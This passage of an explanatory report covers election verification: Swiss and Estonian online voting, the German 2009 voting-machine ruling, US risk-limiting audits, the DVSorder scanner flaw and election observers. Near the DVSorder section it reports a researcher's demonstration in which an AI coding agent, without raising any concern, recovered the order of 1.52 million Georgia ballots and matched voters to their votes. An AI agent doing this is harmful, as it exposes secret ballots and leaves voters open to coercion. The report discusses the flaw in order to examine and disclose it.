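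The other cantons concluded that their procedures work if people follow them. As a precaution, Graubünden, St Gallen and Thurgau decided to replace each of their three USB sticks. All the cantons checked who could open the safes, and they now keep an extra copy of the administrators' password on an encrypted offline computer. The copy protects well against faulty sticks and forgotten PINs, but less well against a dishonest insider, because the administrators also control the safe where the computer is kept.

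### Internet voting in late 2026

In April 2026, the Chancellery judged the failure very unlikely to recur and allowed trials to continue elsewhere, in Graubünden, St Gallen and Thurgau. Lucerne and Neuchâtel joined them later that year. Inside IT's *Kantone weiten Tests von E-Voting aus* (2026) gives figures for the vote of 29 November.

| Canton | Who could vote online | Use on 29 November 2026 | Plans |
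|---|---|---|---|
| Graubünden | 10,595 registered voters | 18.4% of votes cast | 48 of 100 municipalities from February 2027 |
| Lucerne | About 7,072 citizens abroad | About 1,850 votes | Six municipalities from 2028 |
| Neuchâtel | 19,115 registered voters | 9,755 votes | Expansion planned |
| St Gallen | Citizens abroad and voters in 66 of 75 municipalities | 16,740 votes | Expansion planned |
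| Thurgau | Nearly a third of about 183,900 voters | Not reported | More municipalities, probably from 2027 |

Internet voting remains a small part of Swiss democracy. In September 2025, the four cantons then taking part asked to admit about 159,500 voters, or 2.84 per cent of the national electorate, according to the Swiss Federal Council's *The Federal Council renews basic licences for online voting* (2025). The number is growing. In Neuchâtel, 51 per cent of those registered for online voting used it, while turnout in the whole canton was 42 per cent. These figures don't show that internet voting raises turnout, because people who register for it are probably keener voters to begin with.

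Basel's figures also give reason to doubt that voters abroad need online voting. In March, the lost online votes came from about 20 per cent of those entitled to vote online. In September, when online voting was suspended, turnout among citizens abroad was 22 per cent. The two votes concerned different questions, and nobody knows how many ballots arrived too late, but many people evidently still voted on paper.

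Geneva also plans to return to internet voting, using Swiss Post's system. Its parliament passed the law for this by 78 votes to 8 in autumn 2026, and the canton hopes to start on 6 June 2027. Only the right-wing Swiss People's Party opposed the law, arguing that Geneva should wait until the technology was secure. In Basel, the government accepted a complaint from a voter abroad and acknowledged that it had violated her political rights. She also wanted it to rule on whether officials had been careless, but the Federal Supreme Court declined to hear her case because she had already won the finding she had asked for.

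### Estonia

Unlike Switzerland, Estonia offers internet voting to its whole electorate. In the 2023 parliamentary election, about 51 per cent of voters voted online. Voters identify themselves with a state-issued digital identity. They can vote repeatedly during the voting period, and only the last vote counts, which gives some protection against coercion. To check a vote, they scan a code on the computer screen with a phone, which then shows the candidate recorded. Only about one online voter in twenty does this. Even so, if software changed 100 votes and could not predict who would check, the chance of nobody noticing would be below 1 per cent. A voter who saw the wrong name, however, would struggle to prove that the computer was at fault. Appointed auditors check the shuffling and decryption, so the public has to trust others to verify the count, as in Switzerland. Observers from the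 Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe have repeatedly called for more detailed legislation and stronger verifiability.

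## Germany: the ruling that citizens must be able to check without expert knowledge

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court (2009) ruled on 3 March that where officials use electronic voting machines, citizens must be able to check the essential steps of the election "reliably and without special expert knowledge". The cryptographic proofs that Swiss law accepts in place of paper may not meet this standard, because few voters could judge such a proof themselves.

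### The machines and the complaint

In the 2005 election to the Bundestag, the national parliament, about two million people in five states voted on computers made by the Dutch company Nedap. Like the paperless American DREs, these machines stored votes only in electronic memory. When voting ended, they added them up and could print the totals. Officials could compare the number of votes with the number of people who had voted, but they could not tell whether the machine had credited the votes to the right parties.

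A federal technical institute had tested sample machines, and the Interior Ministry had approved them. The ministry refused to publish the test reports, citing Nedap's business secrets. Each machine could display a checksum, a short code computed from its software, as evidence that it was running the approved version. But the machine's own software computed that code, so a manipulated program might have displayed the expected one.

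Two citizens objected to the election and asked for a new vote on paper in the affected constituencies. The Bundestag unanimously rejected their objections in December 2006, so the citizens went to the Federal Constitutional Court. The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, told the judges that it had examined a closely related Nedap machine with a Dutch campaign group. It said that someone with brief training could replace the machine's memory chips in under five minutes, and that the new software could move votes from one party to another. The ministry answered that people can rig paper elections too, and that official testing and secure local storage gave enough protection.

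### What the court decided and what it left open

The judges held that using the machines had violated the constitution because nobody could check what they had recorded, so the court did not have to settle how easily someone could hack them. The ministry's ordinance on voting machines was also unconstitutional because it did not require such a check. The court relied on the principle that elections must be public, which the constitution's articles on elections and democracy do not mention. The judges derived it from Article 38, which requires general, direct, free, equal and secret elections, together with Article 20, which makes Germany a democracy whose state authority comes from the people.

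The judges let the 2005 election result stand. There was no sign that any machine had malfunctioned or been tampered with, and they gave more weight to preserving an elected parliament than to an error that had at most a marginal effect on its seats.

The court also left in force the statute that permits voting machines, because some machines could meet the new standard, such as one that prints a paper record for the voter to inspect or one that scans a ballot the voter has marked. It expressly declined to decide whether any other technology could meet the standard, so it neither approved nor ruled out cryptographic voting. It also did not decide whether the ministry should have published the source code and test reports.

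### From public elections to checks by laypeople

The Federal Constitutional Court started from the premise that elections must be public, and gave three grounds for it. In a democracy, an election hands the people's power to parliament, so the people must be able to check that this happened lawfully. In a republic, elections are a matter for all citizens, and so is checking them. Under the rule of law, people must be able to see what state bodies do.

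The rule has exceptions. Voters mark their ballots in secret. Postal voters can't follow their ballots to the count, but the judges accepted this because postal voting allows more people to take part. They refused to make an exception for speed, since paper elections already produced a preliminary result within hours. They also refused to make one for preventing counting errors, because a machine that also keeps a paper record can prevent them.

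The judges explained that "public" means citizens must be able to examine the essential steps, above all the casting and counting of votes. A voter must be able to check that the machine has recorded the vote correctly, at least in a form that officials could use for a recount. A message on a screen is not enough, and neither is a recount inside the same machine. Officials can do some of their preparatory work out of public view.

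The third premise is that this examination must not require special technical knowledge. The court inferred this from the republican ground, because if checking is every citizen's task, every citizen must be able to do it. This inference is the weakest step in the argument. Everyone has the right to defend themselves in court, for example, yet most people rely on a lawyer to do it well. The judges added that outsiders can hardly detect software errors, and that one error can affect every machine running the program, whereas rigging a paper election takes much more effort and carries a high risk of discovery. These are good reasons to demand strong checks, but they do not show that laypeople must carry them out.

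Finally, the judges held that expert certification cannot replace the citizen's own check. Testing takes place long before the vote, and only specialists can evaluate it. The judges also rejected publishing the source code as a substitute, along with seals, guarded storage and criminal penalties.

### Four test cases

A hand count easily meets the standard, since anyone who can see and add can follow it. But a citizen can watch only one polling station, so the standard has to mean that any citizen could check any part of the election, not that each citizen checks all of it.

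Suppose Germany published encrypted votes and proofs, as Helios does, and Alice asked an expert she trusts to check them. The evidence would be public and would cover the whole count, which no single observer can watch. But checking the proofs takes a suitable program and the knowledge to judge it, so Alice's check would fail the third premise as the court worded it. The objections to certification would only partly apply, because her expert would examine the real votes after the election and she would choose the expert herself. She still couldn't judge the expert's work.

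A random audit of paper ballots falls between these two cases. Citizens can watch it, and most people can see that if one ballot in ten were wrong, a random sample of 100 would almost certainly include a wrong one. Working out exactly when the sample is large enough takes statistics that few voters know. The judgment probably allows such an audit as an additional check, because a full hand count of the paper is still possible. The audit would be harder to defend if citizens could not obtain a full count.

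The last case is the formula that turns votes into seats. The basic method is to divide every party's votes by the same number and round the results, choosing that number so that the seats add up to the right total. If three parties win 530,000, 280,000 and 190,000 votes and there are ten seats, dividing by 100,000 gives 5.3, 2.8 and 1.9, which round to five, three and two seats. The German rules of 2020 were much more complicated. A party could win more constituencies in a state than its share of the vote entitled it to, and other parties then received extra seats to make up for all but three of these surplus seats.

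The court upheld those rules by five votes to three. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's *The 2020 Federal Elections Act is constitutional* (2023), the majority accepted that voters would probably not understand the details from the law alone. The majority considered it enough that election officials could apply the rules and that voters could learn their general effect from other sources, such as official model calculations. The dissenting judges argued that elections are the common affair of all citizens, so the law itself must let voters see how their vote may affect parliament.

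That case was about how clearly parliament must write its laws, so it did not overrule the 2009 judgment. But it counts against a strict reading of that judgment, because it lets voters depend on experts to explain a step that decides who sits in parliament. Still, once someone has explained the seat formula, a patient citizen can repeat the calculation by hand from the published totals, whereas nobody could realistically do the same with the encrypted votes of a real election.

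Parliament replaced the 2020 formula in June 2023, and the Federal Constitutional Court largely upheld the new rules (*The 2023 Federal Elections Act is largely compatible with the Basic Law*, 2024).

### Can an expert check on the citizen's behalf?

Benaloh and colleagues, who were not writing about German law, say one advantage of verifiable voting is that voters can choose whom to rely on. This would have been an improvement on 2005, when even a party with suspicions could not have its own experts examine the test reports because Nedap kept them secret.

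The judgment leaves some room for this view because it does not specify how strong verifiability must be. Langer, Schmidt and Volkamer, who had testified in the case as an expert, pointed this out four months later in *Verifizierbarkeit elektronischer Wahlen*. They also compared how much two designs would require of voters.

In the first, by Andrew Neff, the machine encrypts a row of paired digits, each 0 or 1, for every candidate. The two digits in each pair match in the chosen candidate's row and differ in all the others. The machine gives a value for each pair in the chosen row, and the voter then makes it open the encryption of either the left or the right digit. If the digits in a pair differ when they should match, one of them will not equal the given value, so the voter has an even chance of detecting the fraud. With ten such pairs, the fraud would go undetected about once in a thousand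 attempts. Langer and colleagues found the method promising but thought it required expertise from the voter.

The other design, Ronald Rivest's ThreeBallot, uses no cryptography. The ballot has three columns, and the voter marks a candidate in two of them to show support or in one to show opposition. The voter separates the columns, casts all three and keeps a copy of one to look up later. Officials subtract the number of voters from each candidate's marks, so 160 marks from 100 voters make 60 votes. This design requires much less technical understanding, but voters may well find it confusing to mark candidates they oppose. Langer and colleagues concluded that a check that requires nothing of voters is hardly achievable.

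Richter, Langer and colleagues, in *Verifizierbarkeit und Öffentlichkeitsgrundsatz bei elektronischen Wahlen*, argued more firmly against delegating the checking to experts. They accepted that cryptographic verification can check an election far more thoroughly than people at a polling station can. But they objected that only experts can do this checking, while the judgment requires that laypeople be able to check Bundestag elections. They doubted that anyone could explain the proofs simply enough without asking voters to take crucial points on trust. Designers of such systems have had similar doubts. *OpenVoting* (2019) presents a verifiable voting protocol but leaves open whether it is simple enough to pass the German test.

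In *Publicly Understandable Electronic Voting*, Gat (2026) argues that the ruling effectively disqualifies systems based on complex cryptography, because voters must run software to check the proofs and that software may be malicious. Gat proposes a system that voters could check even if every program they used were malicious. In the polling booth, a transparent lottery machine draws a number for each voter. The voter's receipt shows that number beside their chosen candidate, and numbers from earlier voters beside the other candidates. Officials later publish every number with its candidate, in lists of around 5,000 votes that a person could count by hand. This system weakens ballot secrecy, because someone with access to the authority's data could work out from a receipt how the voter voted.

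Richter and Gat have the better case on the wording of the judgment. The Federal Constitutional Court wrote that each citizen must be able to verify the central steps, and it named no kind of expert who could do so instead. The College Park election also gives a practical reason for caution about relying on experts. When experts changed the verifier after the election, an ordinary voter could not tell whether the change was legitimate, whereas a third person can look at a paper ballot when two others disagree about it.

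### The Austrian student elections

Austria's constitutional court soon faced a similar question. Students could vote online in the May 2009 elections to their national union and its university branches, and several student groups challenged the results. One complained that nine hours was far too little time to assess the source code. On 13 December 2011, the court struck down the rules for online voting because they did not specify how the election commissions could check that the system had worked correctly (Verfassungsgerichtshof, 2011).

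Austria's constitutional court, the Verfassungsgerichtshof, used almost the same test as the German court but applied it to the election commission, not to every citizen. The commission had to be able to check the essential steps without special knowledge or help from experts, and certification by experts could not replace this check. In an earlier order in the same case, the court had said that voters should also be able to satisfy themselves that the election was sound, but with expert help if necessary.

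The Austrian court also held that the German constitutional argument did not apply to student union elections. The German case had concerned a national parliament, and the court found no general principle of public elections in the Austrian constitution that would cover a student union. It therefore based its decision on the statute governing student elections. The decision supports letting voters delegate checking, but a cryptographic system would still have trouble meeting its standard, because few election commissions could check a zero-knowledge proof without an expert.

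The ruling had little immediate effect. The complaints succeeded, but it was legally too late to repeat the election, according to the Verfassungsgerichtshof's *E-Voting als gesetzwidrig aufgehoben* (2011). The government had already dropped online voting for the 2011 student elections, mainly because few Austrians had the smart cards they needed to identify themselves, according to the Council of Europe's *National report Austria*. Kripp argues that the judges set the conditions for lawful online voting rather than ending it. This is legally correct, since the minister could have issued more precise rules.

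### What Germany does now

Germans vote for the Bundestag on paper, at a polling station or by post, and election workers count the ballots by hand. *Voting machines*, published by the Bundeswahlleiterin, the federal official in charge of elections, gives 2005 as the last Bundestag election with voting machines. The judgment would still allow machines with a paper record. But Nedap's machines had appealed mainly because they promised faster results and lower costs, and a paper record that people may have to count by hand reduces both advantages.

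Richter and colleagues concluded that the full requirement does not extend to elections for social insurance bodies, universities or works councils, though laypeople must still be able to follow the count. Private clubs can decide how much their members should be able to check. A computing society, whose members may have the necessary knowledge, could reasonably choose a cryptographic system that Bundestag elections could not use.

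## Risk-limiting audits in Colorado, Georgia and other states

Germans count their ballots by hand, so they have no machine count to audit. American ballots often list dozens of contests, and election offices usually count them with scanners. A growing number of states check the scanners with risk-limiting audits of the paper ballots. Colorado was the first to do this statewide, in 2017.

### Dice, a list and a box of ballots

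Texas held its first mandatory statewide audit in November 2026. *Planning for Risk-Limiting Audits* (2026), the Texas Secretary of State's training slides for county officials, sets out the procedure. During the election, counties store the paper ballots securely and record who handles them. They then draw up a ballot manifest, a list of every batch of ballots and how many it holds. They can take these numbers from poll lists and from the cover sheets on batches of postal ballots. If they relied on the scanners alone, the audit would miss any ballots that a scanner had missed.

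The manifest in effect numbers every ballot without anyone writing on the ballots. If the first box holds 400 ballots and the second 300, ballot 538 is the 138th in the second box.

Next, officials roll dice in public. Texas used 20 ten-sided dice (Radcliffe, 2026, *Texas launches audit of Senate race results after Democratic sweep*). In Georgia that May, twenty people each rolled one die (Homan, 2026, *Georgia officials kicked off an audit of this month’s election*). The 20 digits form a seed, which a computer program turns into a list of ballots to fetch. The same seed always gives the same list, so anyone can rerun the program and check that officials pulled the right ballots.

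Nobody can predict which records will be selected before the dice are rolled. Counties must finish their manifests and report their results before the roll, because anyone who could still change the records afterward could correct the selected ones and leave the rest false. Takoma Park likewise used stock prices to make its selection unpredictable.

County workers then find the selected ballots, read them by hand and enter the votes. The state calculates whether the evidence meets the risk limit. If it does, the audit ends. Otherwise, the state draws more ballots and may eventually order a full hand count.

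Several states use Arlo, open-source software from Ben Adida's nonprofit VotingWorks, to draw the samples and do the arithmetic. Outsiders don't have to trust the software, because they can repeat the calculation using the seed, the manifest, the reported results and the hand counts.

### Comparing paper with electronic records

In a ballot-comparison audit, officials check each selected ballot against its cast vote record, the machine's electronic record of the votes on that ballot. Suppose the records from 100,000 ballots give Adams 52,500 votes and Baker 47,500, a margin of 5 per cent. If Adams did not win, errors in the records must account for the whole 5,000-vote lead. The worst possible error on one ballot, recording a Baker vote as an Adams vote, adds two votes to the lead. So at least 2,500 records, or one in 40, would have to be wrong.

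If one record in 40 is wrong, the chance that n randomly drawn ballots all match their records is 0.975^n, which falls below 5 per cent at 119 ballots. If officials check 119 ballots and find no mismatch, they can stop the audit with a 5 per cent risk limit.

Real audits also have to cope with occasional errors, so statisticians use a slightly larger sample:

n ≈ 2γ × ln(1/α) / m

Here α is the risk limit, m is the margin as a share of the ballots, ln is the natural logarithm and γ is a safety factor of about 1.04. With a 5 per cent risk limit and a 5 per cent margin, the formula gives about 125 ballots, provided they all match.

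The safety factor, γ, keeps a single error from forcing a full hand count. If γ were exactly 1, one Baker vote recorded for Adams would force that count. With γ at 1.04, officials can make up for that error by finding about 135 more matching ballots. A lesser error, such as a blank ballot recorded as a vote for Adams, takes about 27 more.

The sample size needed depends much more on the margin than on the number of voters, which does not appear in the formula. If one record in 40 is wrong, a sample of 125 has about a 4 per cent chance of missing every error, whether 100,000 people voted or 100 million. The number of voters matters only in very small elections, where the sample is a large share of the ballots. A narrower lead takes fewer wrong records to overturn, and rarer errors are harder to find, so a close election needs a larger sample.

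### Betting on the reported winner

Many scanners cannot link an electronic record to a particular paper ballot. Officials can then use ballot polling, in which they look only at the paper ballots and check whether the sample favours the reported winner strongly enough to confirm the result. MIT Election Lab dates the best-known rule, BRAVO, to 2011 and credits it to Mark Lindeman, Philip Stark and Vincent Yates.

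BRAVO works like a series of bets. An auditor starts with an imaginary dollar and multiplies it by 1.05 for each Adams ballot and by 0.95 for each Baker ballot. The 1.05 is twice Adams's reported share of 52.5 per cent. The audit stops when the money reaches $20, which is the starting dollar divided by the risk limit of 0.05.

If Adams really tied or lost, at most half the ballots are for Adams, so the average multiplier is at most 1 and the auditor can't expect to make money. The chance of ever turning $1 into $20 is then at most one in 20, however long the auditor plays, which is the 5 per cent risk limit.

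If Adams really won by the reported margin, the money tends to grow slowly. A typical 40 ballots include 21 for Adams and 19 for Baker, which multiplies the money by 1.05^21 × 0.95^19, or about 1.05. It takes about 60 such groups to reach $20, so the audit needs about 2,400 ballots on average. An individual audit can be much shorter or longer, depending on which ballots are drawn.

A ballot-polling audit needs an average sample of roughly 2 × ln(1/α) / m² ballots, where α is the risk limit and m is the margin. Halving the margin therefore quadruples the polling sample, but only doubles the sample for a comparison audit. The table assumes a 5 per cent risk limit and two candidates.

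| Margin | Ballot comparison, no errors | Ballot polling, average |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 62 | 610 |
| 5% | 125 | 2,400 |
| 1% | 620 | 60,000 |
| 0.23% | 2,700 | 1.1 million |

Later polling methods need fewer ballots than BRAVO. One of them, ALPHA, adjusts its bets as the auditor sees more ballots.

A batch-comparison audit needs less from the scanner than ballot comparison does. Officials count a whole batch by hand and compare the result with the machine's total for that batch. In *The State of Risk-Limiting Audit Implementation*, Vander Roest gives the example of a contest with a 10 per cent margin and a 5 per cent risk limit. The audit requires 32 batches whether the election has 1,000 or only 32, and with only 32 it is a full hand count. Workers handle many more ballots this way, because errors may be concentrated in a few batches and counting more of one batch reveals little about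 the others. But people can easily follow the check, whereas Vander Roest, who worked for VotingWorks, found ballot polling hard to explain to the public.

### Colorado's head start

Colorado authorised pilots of risk-limiting audits in 2009, held its first in Arapahoe County in 2013 and extended the audits to all its counties in 2017. It had an advantage over many other states because its counties scan ballots centrally, on high-speed scanners that can link each vote record to its paper ballot. The 2017 audit did not overturn any result.

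Not every Colorado county had equipment that allowed ballot comparison. A method called SUITE combines comparison in some counties with ballot polling in others, so that a statewide contest still has a single risk limit. MIT Election Lab reports that only Colorado has used SUITE. In November 2026, Colorado's audit again found no discrepancies, according to Focal News' *Colorado's Post-Election Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results, Secretary of State Says* (2026).

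Published counts of the states that have followed Colorado differ widely. MIT Election Lab found that seven states required risk-limiting audits in August 2026, six had run pilots and three let officials choose them. These add up to sixteen, the same number of states that "conduct" such audits according to the Movement Advancement Project's *Risk Limiting Audits*. Those sixteen states contain 49 per cent of eligible voters, but the audits do not necessarily cover half the country's votes, since a pilot may include only a few counties. The U.S. Election Assistance Commission's *Election Audits Across the United States* (2025) notes that no national auditing standard exists, so each list depends on its compiler's definition.

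Most states still use an older kind of audit that checks a fixed share of machines, precincts or ballots. That share can be more than necessary after a landslide and too little after a close race. Legislators would often have to change the law to replace these audits, and MIT Election Lab suggests that many of them care whether an audit takes place but not which kind.

### Georgia: from one contest to twenty

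Georgia had barely begun piloting risk-limiting audits when it had the closest presidential result in the country in November 2020, with Joe Biden leading Donald Trump by 11,779 votes out of about 5 million. Ballot polling would have required sampling more than a million ballots, so officials decided it was more efficient to count them all. VotingWorks' *Risk-Limiting Audit Report* (2020) describes how workers in all 159 counties sorted and counted 41,881 batches by hand between 11 and 19 November. Their count confirmed that Biden had won.

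Georgia then switched to batch comparison. At the 2020 margin, this would have required checking 1,274 of roughly 13,000 batches. In 2022, with a wider margin, the audit needed only 36. Officials added 292 more so that every county would audit at least one batch of machine-printed ballots and one of hand-marked ballots.

Georgia's legislature expanded the audits in a 2026 special session. According to Verified Voting's *Georgia Audit Laws*, they now cover contests for president, both houses of Congress, governor, lieutenant governor, secretary of state and attorney general, plus one other statewide contest. The law caps the risk limit at 6 per cent in 2026 and 5 per cent from 2028. WSB-TV's *Georgia’s secretary of state touts vote audits ahead of midterms* (2026) reports that the state audited one contest after each statewide election until 2025 and two after the May 2026 primaries. It audited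 20 contests in November.

That audit took about a week. Focal News' *Georgia's Largest-Ever Risk-Limiting Audit Confirms 2026 Midterm Results With 99.98% Match* (2026) reports that workers counted 600 batches containing 1,050,204 ballots. They checked some ballots for more than one contest, making about 1.54 million checks. About 300 of these did not match, which officials attributed to normal hand-counting errors. Brad Raffensperger, the secretary of state, said the audit gave voters "hard, mathematical proof that their vote is secure." He overstates what the audit shows, since even a perfectly run audit with a 5 per cent limit may let one wrong outcome in 20 stand. The audit also checks who won, and can easily miss an error in one person's vote.

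### Texas and the complaint that the sample is too small

The Texas legislature required statewide audits in 2021 and allowed five years for pilots. The first contests included the US Senate race, in which the Democrat James Talarico beat the Republican Ken Paxton by about 1.19 million votes, or 12 percentage points. The procedure in the Texas slides appears to be a form of ballot polling. At a 5 per cent risk limit, the ballot-polling method BRAVO would need to sample about 420 of some 10 million ballots, on average, to confirm a 12-point lead.

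If Talarico had really tied or lost, the chance that at least 56 per cent of 420 random ballots would be for him would be below 1 per cent, so the sample was strong evidence that he won. Many people still find such a small sample hard to accept. Lara Logan, a former CBS correspondent, called the audit "worse than useless" and demanded that officials check all the paper. The activist Joe Oltmann objected that "A dice roll is not an audit," but the dice are essential because they stop officials from choosing which ballots to check.

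Logan and Oltmann also asked for things that a ballot count cannot provide. Logan wanted an investigation into voters' eligibility, and Oltmann wanted records of who had handled the ballots. Oltmann's demand is reasonable, because if someone replaces ballots before the audit, a sample and a full hand count will both confirm the wrong winner. Stark and Wagner's compliance audit, which checks seals and custody logs before anyone counts, is meant to prevent this. Georgia requires officials to log the seal numbers on ballot containers before and after the audit, but the log only helps if someone compares it with the seals and acts when they differ.

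### When a machine prints the ballot

A more serious objection is that the paper ballot itself may misstate the voter's choices. In Georgia, people who vote in person use ballot-marking devices, touchscreen machines that print a paper ballot. According to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution, the ballots in 2024 showed each voter's choices both as readable text and as a QR code. Scanners counted the codes and auditors counted the text, so the audit could catch a device that printed the right name with the wrong code. But as with STAR-Vote, if a device printed the wrong name and a matching code, only the voter could notice.

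Researchers at the University of Michigan, including the computer scientist J. Alex Halderman, tested whether voters would notice altered ballots. Their paper, *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?* (2020), describes a realistic polling place where 241 people voted on machines that changed one choice on every printed ballot. Without prompting, only 40 per cent looked over their ballots, and 6.6 per cent told a poll worker that something was wrong. Signs made little difference, but a spoken reminder after the ballot had printed helped considerably.

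If devices in a real election changed one ballot in 100 and 6.6 per cent of the affected voters complained, poll workers would hear one true complaint for about every 1,500 voters. Switching one vote in 100 shifts the margin by two points, more than enough to reverse Georgia's result in 2020. As in Fulton, officials would struggle to tell an attack from ordinary mistakes.

The Center for Civic Design's *How voters review and verify ballots* helps explain why so few people check their printed ballots. Its researchers watched 35 people vote once on hand-marked paper and once on a ballot-marking device. Fewer than half realised that officials would count the printed sheet as their vote. Some took it for a receipt, and many thought the machine had already recorded their vote. Most trusted the machine to print what they had seen on the screen, as they trusted a printer at home.

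The same study also supports the devices. Of the 16 people who made a mistake on a device, 11 corrected it, compared with only one of the 11 who made a mistake on hand-marked paper. The Georgia Secretary of State's *New Georgia Audit Reveals Every Ballot Error Came from Hand-Marked Ballots* (2026) similarly concludes, from a separate audit of more than 1.1 million ballot images from a June runoff, that hand-marking carries the greatest risk of misreading what a voter wanted.

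This is a good reason to offer the devices, especially to people who have trouble marking paper. It doesn't answer the security objection, because an image of a printed ballot can't show what the voter touched on the screen. Voters' mistakes are also likely to affect both sides to some extent, whereas an attacker would change votes in one direction. For an audit to give strong evidence, most voters should mark paper by hand, or poll workers should remind each voter to read the printed ballot.

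### Audits in name only

Some audits also cannot correct a wrong result. According to a report on the 2024 election quoted by the Connecticut website CTVotersCount, none of the audits in Georgia, Pennsylvania and Nevada met the requirements of a true risk-limiting audit. Pennsylvania had agreed in a court settlement to audit every contest this way, but the report found that the state audited only the treasurer's race. Michigan examined its paper ballots months after certifying the results.

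Georgia audits elections before certifying the results, but Verified Voting notes that state law does not specify whether an audit can change the official result. In 2020, the hand count supported the reported winner, and its totals did not replace the original ones. If a future hand count found a different winner, officials might still certify the loser. The risk limit would then mean little, since it is supposed to cap the chance that a wrong outcome stands. The legislature could fix this by making a full hand count binding.

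Vander Roest conceded that the 2020 pilots had not met every standard but considered them better than any existing method. That is a fair defence of a pilot, and even an imperfect audit may reveal a faulty scanner. The defence is less convincing for a permanent programme that officials describe to voters as proof.

### Whether audits persuade anyone

Officials often say that audits will raise public confidence. Jacob Jaffe and colleagues tested this with survey experiments on about 2,000 Americans in *Trust in the Count* (2024). They found that who ran an audit and how they announced the results affected people's trust more than the size of the discrepancy the audit found.

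This is encouraging for officials who roll their dice in public, but it also means that the strength of the statistical evidence may do little to persuade voters. An audit with a trusted organiser could reassure people even without a proper stopping rule. The respondents were also judging descriptions of audits, and someone whose candidate has just lost a real election may be much harder to convince, as the reaction in Texas suggests.

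### The order of 1.5 million ballots

Ballot comparison is the most efficient kind of audit, but it needs a record of every ballot and a way to match each record to its paper ballot. Publishing these records makes the audit more convincing, because outsiders can add them up and check the reported totals. It also prevents officials from quietly changing a record after seeing the paper ballot. But anyone who can work out whose ballot a record describes learns how that person voted.

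*The DVSorder Vulnerability* (Crimmins, Narayanan and colleagues, 2022) disclosed such a problem in two models of scanner made by Dominion Voting Systems. Polling places in parts of 21 states used them. The scanners gave each ballot a number that looked random, and another computer later shuffled the records to hide the order in which people had voted. But the records kept their numbers, which the scanners had generated by a predictable rule.

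Suppose, for example, that a scanner labels the first ballot 1 and finds each new label by tripling the previous one and keeping the remainder after division by 7. The labels run 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5. They look random, but anyone who knows the rule can put the shuffled ballots back in the order they were scanned.

Anyone who knows the order in which ballots were cast and when a person voted can work out how that person voted. Many scanners display how many ballots they have taken, so a man who votes right after his wife can note the number and later find her ballot. Observers, check-in records and video from the polling place can also reveal the order in which people voted.

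Max Springer, an AI researcher at Princeton, showed how easy the attack had become. In *An Algorithmic Failure Beneath the Secret Ballot* (Princeton CITP, 2026), Springer describes giving the published research on the flaw to a $20 AI coding agent. Within hours, using only public records, the agent had recovered the order of 1.52 million ballots from Georgia's May primary, or 98.9 per cent of the in-person ballots in 114 counties. It never refused or raised a concern.

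The ballot records and early-voting lists alone revealed how about 1 per cent of early in-person voters had voted, for example because only one Democrat had voted in a precinct on a particular day. Springer then added scanner logs and check-in records for Heard County and a busy site in Cherokee County. The agent matched most of Heard County's 650 early in-person voters to a specific ballot and placed the rest to within a single swap. It did equally well with 1,860 early voters at the Cherokee County site.

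Many places had installed an update from Dominion, which has since been sold and renamed Liberty Vote, that reportedly fixes the flaw, but Georgia had not. Brumback (2026), in *The secret ballot has been an article of faith in US elections*, reports that a member of the State Election Board proposed in August to make the secretary of state install it before the November election. The secretary of state's office replied that it had not certified the update, that installation would take months and that the legislature had not provided the money. The board rejected the proposal, partly because some members doubted that they had the power to order the installation.

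Instead, the office told counties to pass on requests for sensitive records, so that it could black out the revealing parts or refuse the request. It also began working with a vendor to scramble the order of the records before releasing them, but Georgia cannot take back the records it has already released. Gabriel Sterling, a senior official there, argued that postal ballots would be easier to use for vote buying or coercion than the scanner flaw. He is probably right when the voter cooperates or lives with the person applying the pressure. But the scanner flaw exposes people who voted alone in a booth and never learn that someone has looked up their vote.

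Crimmins and colleagues wanted officials to keep publishing the votes so that the public could examine them. They supplied a free tool that removes the revealing numbers. However, until the scanners have the update, insiders and anyone who steals the originals can still read them.

Georgia's audits don't need these records, because batch comparison uses only the total for each batch. The state could have withheld the records without weakening its audits, though outsiders would have lost a way to check the full count. A state that wants the smaller samples that ballot comparison allows has to keep the link between paper and record while hiding the link between record and voter. Central scanning of postal ballots makes this much easier, because the scanning order is unrelated to when people voted. STAR-Vote's separate list for each contest was another attempt to solve this problem.

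Marilyn Marks of the Coalition for Good Governance, which had warned of the problem in Georgia, argued that the state should stop recording information that can identify a voter. As a stopgap for November, she proposed collecting the paper ballots in locked boxes, shuffling them and scanning them at a central office. This would have protected voters' privacy even from insiders. But results would have taken longer, and the scanner could not have warned voters who marked too many candidates.

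## Election observers and parallel counts

A risk-limiting audit depends on officials to protect the ballots and follow the procedure honestly. Where voters distrust the officials, observers have to watch them. Observers can also record the result at each polling station before it reaches the people who calculate the national total, and add up the results themselves.

### Who watches, and for whom

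| | Party witnesses | Domestic observers | International missions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sends them | A party or candidate | Civic groups that back no candidate | Foreign or intergovernmental bodies, such as the European Union |
| What they usually see | One polling station, from opening to the count | One station all day, or several in turn | The law, registration and campaign over some weeks, then brief visits to stations |
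| Whom they report to | Their party, which may go to court | Their organisation, which publishes findings | The public and the election authorities |
| Main weakness | They want their side to win | They need official permission and may face reprisals | They are few and need an invitation |

The bias of party witnesses matters less when rivals are in the same room, because each has a reason to expose the other's lies, but it matters much more if officials keep one side's witnesses out. In principle, domestic observers need no invitation from their own government. GNDEM's *Declaration of Global Principles*, a code for citizen observer groups, bases their work on the rights to associate, to seek information and to take part in public affairs. In practice, they often work under tight rules. In Ghana, for example, they may talk to officials and party agents but may not help or interfere.

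International missions have had a common code since October 2005, when observer organisations launched the *Declaration of Principles for International Election Observation* at the United Nations. Under the Declaration, a mission should not take money from the government whose election it is judging, and should be ready to disclose its funders. It should publish its findings soon after the vote and again in a final report. It has to study the whole election, including registration and the campaign, without overemphasising polling day. It should stay away if its presence is likely to make a clearly undemocratic election look legitimate.

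The Declaration also sets conditions for the host government. A mission should not go unless the government invites it early enough and lets it travel anywhere, talk to anyone and choose its own members. Observers must have access to voting technology and to its certification process without signing confidentiality agreements. The German ministry that kept the test reports on Nedap's machines secret would have had trouble meeting this condition. But the Declaration is a pledge among observer organisations and binds no government, so a host that breaks the conditions risks only a critical report or a cancelled mission.

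### Counting a sample of polling stations

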